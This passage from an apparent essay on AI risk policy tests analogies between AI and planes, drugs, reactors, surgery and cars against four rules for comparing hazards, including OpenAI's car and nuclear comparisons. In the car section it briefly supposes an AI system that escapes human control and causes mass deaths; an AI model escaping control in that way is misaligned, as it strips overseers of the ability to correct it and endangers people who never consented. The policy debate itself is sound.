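The strict argument is that nobody should accept a 10% risk from AI because nobody would accept it from a plane, a drug or a reactor. It does badly on the first of these rules because the three hazards have little in common except strict regulation. Passengers choose to fly, patients take a drug because they are ill, and a reactor's neighbours may not have chosen their risk at all. Someone who started from the features of an AI catastrophe, such as mass deaths among people who never consented, would keep the reactor as a comparison and drop the other two.

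The second rule is easier to satisfy. A supporter could agree to drop the comparison if there were good evidence that no AI failure could kill more than a few people. The third is harder. American companies ordered no new reactors for about 30 years after 1978, partly because safety rules had made them expensive, and a similar slowdown in AI could delay new medicines. Supporters would also have to let a developer proceed once it met the standard, which people who want a permanent ban couldn't accept. The fourth rule would require supporters to consider surgery, since patients accept a 10% risk of death when their illness is more dangerous. They can answer that the patient consents and that nobody else dies if the operation fails. The argument therefore holds only against imposing a catastrophic risk on people who haven't agreed to it.

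OpenAI's comparison of AI with cars is an argument for a lenient risk tolerance. Cars are widely used, their accidents are small, and engineers can learn from each one. The same is true of chatbots and their everyday mistakes, but it might not be true of a system that escaped human control. Supporters of the comparison could therefore agree to drop it for any system whose first serious failure might kill thousands of people. Accepting the whole regime for cars as a model would mean accepting driving licences, compulsory insurance and recalls, along with the deaths that came before the safety rules. About a million Americans had died on the roads by the end of 1951, and the United States didn't require seat belts in new cars until 1968.

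OpenAI already partly follows the fourth rule, because it compares AI with nuclear technology as well as with cars. But the two comparisons support conflicting approaches. Governments mostly made cars safer after people had died, whereas nuclear inspectors try to find problems before an accident. OpenAI would need to say which approach applies to which AI systems. The comparison with cars still works for harms that are small enough to learn from.

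These trials also show that the rules need some changes. Victor would break the third rule by borrowing peer review alone, even though he is open about what he wants from it. A better rule would require people either to accept the whole regime or to say which parts they leave out and why.

The first rule is hard to enforce, because everyone already knows that aviation is strictly regulated. A regulator could ask one panel to describe an AI hazard without naming it, and a second panel to match the description to other hazards without knowing it was about AI. The first panel could still slant the result by writing "might kill everyone" or "has killed very few people so far", so both sides would have to agree on the wording. An advocate could satisfy the fourth rule by picking an opposing comparison that is easy to refute, so the other side should choose it.
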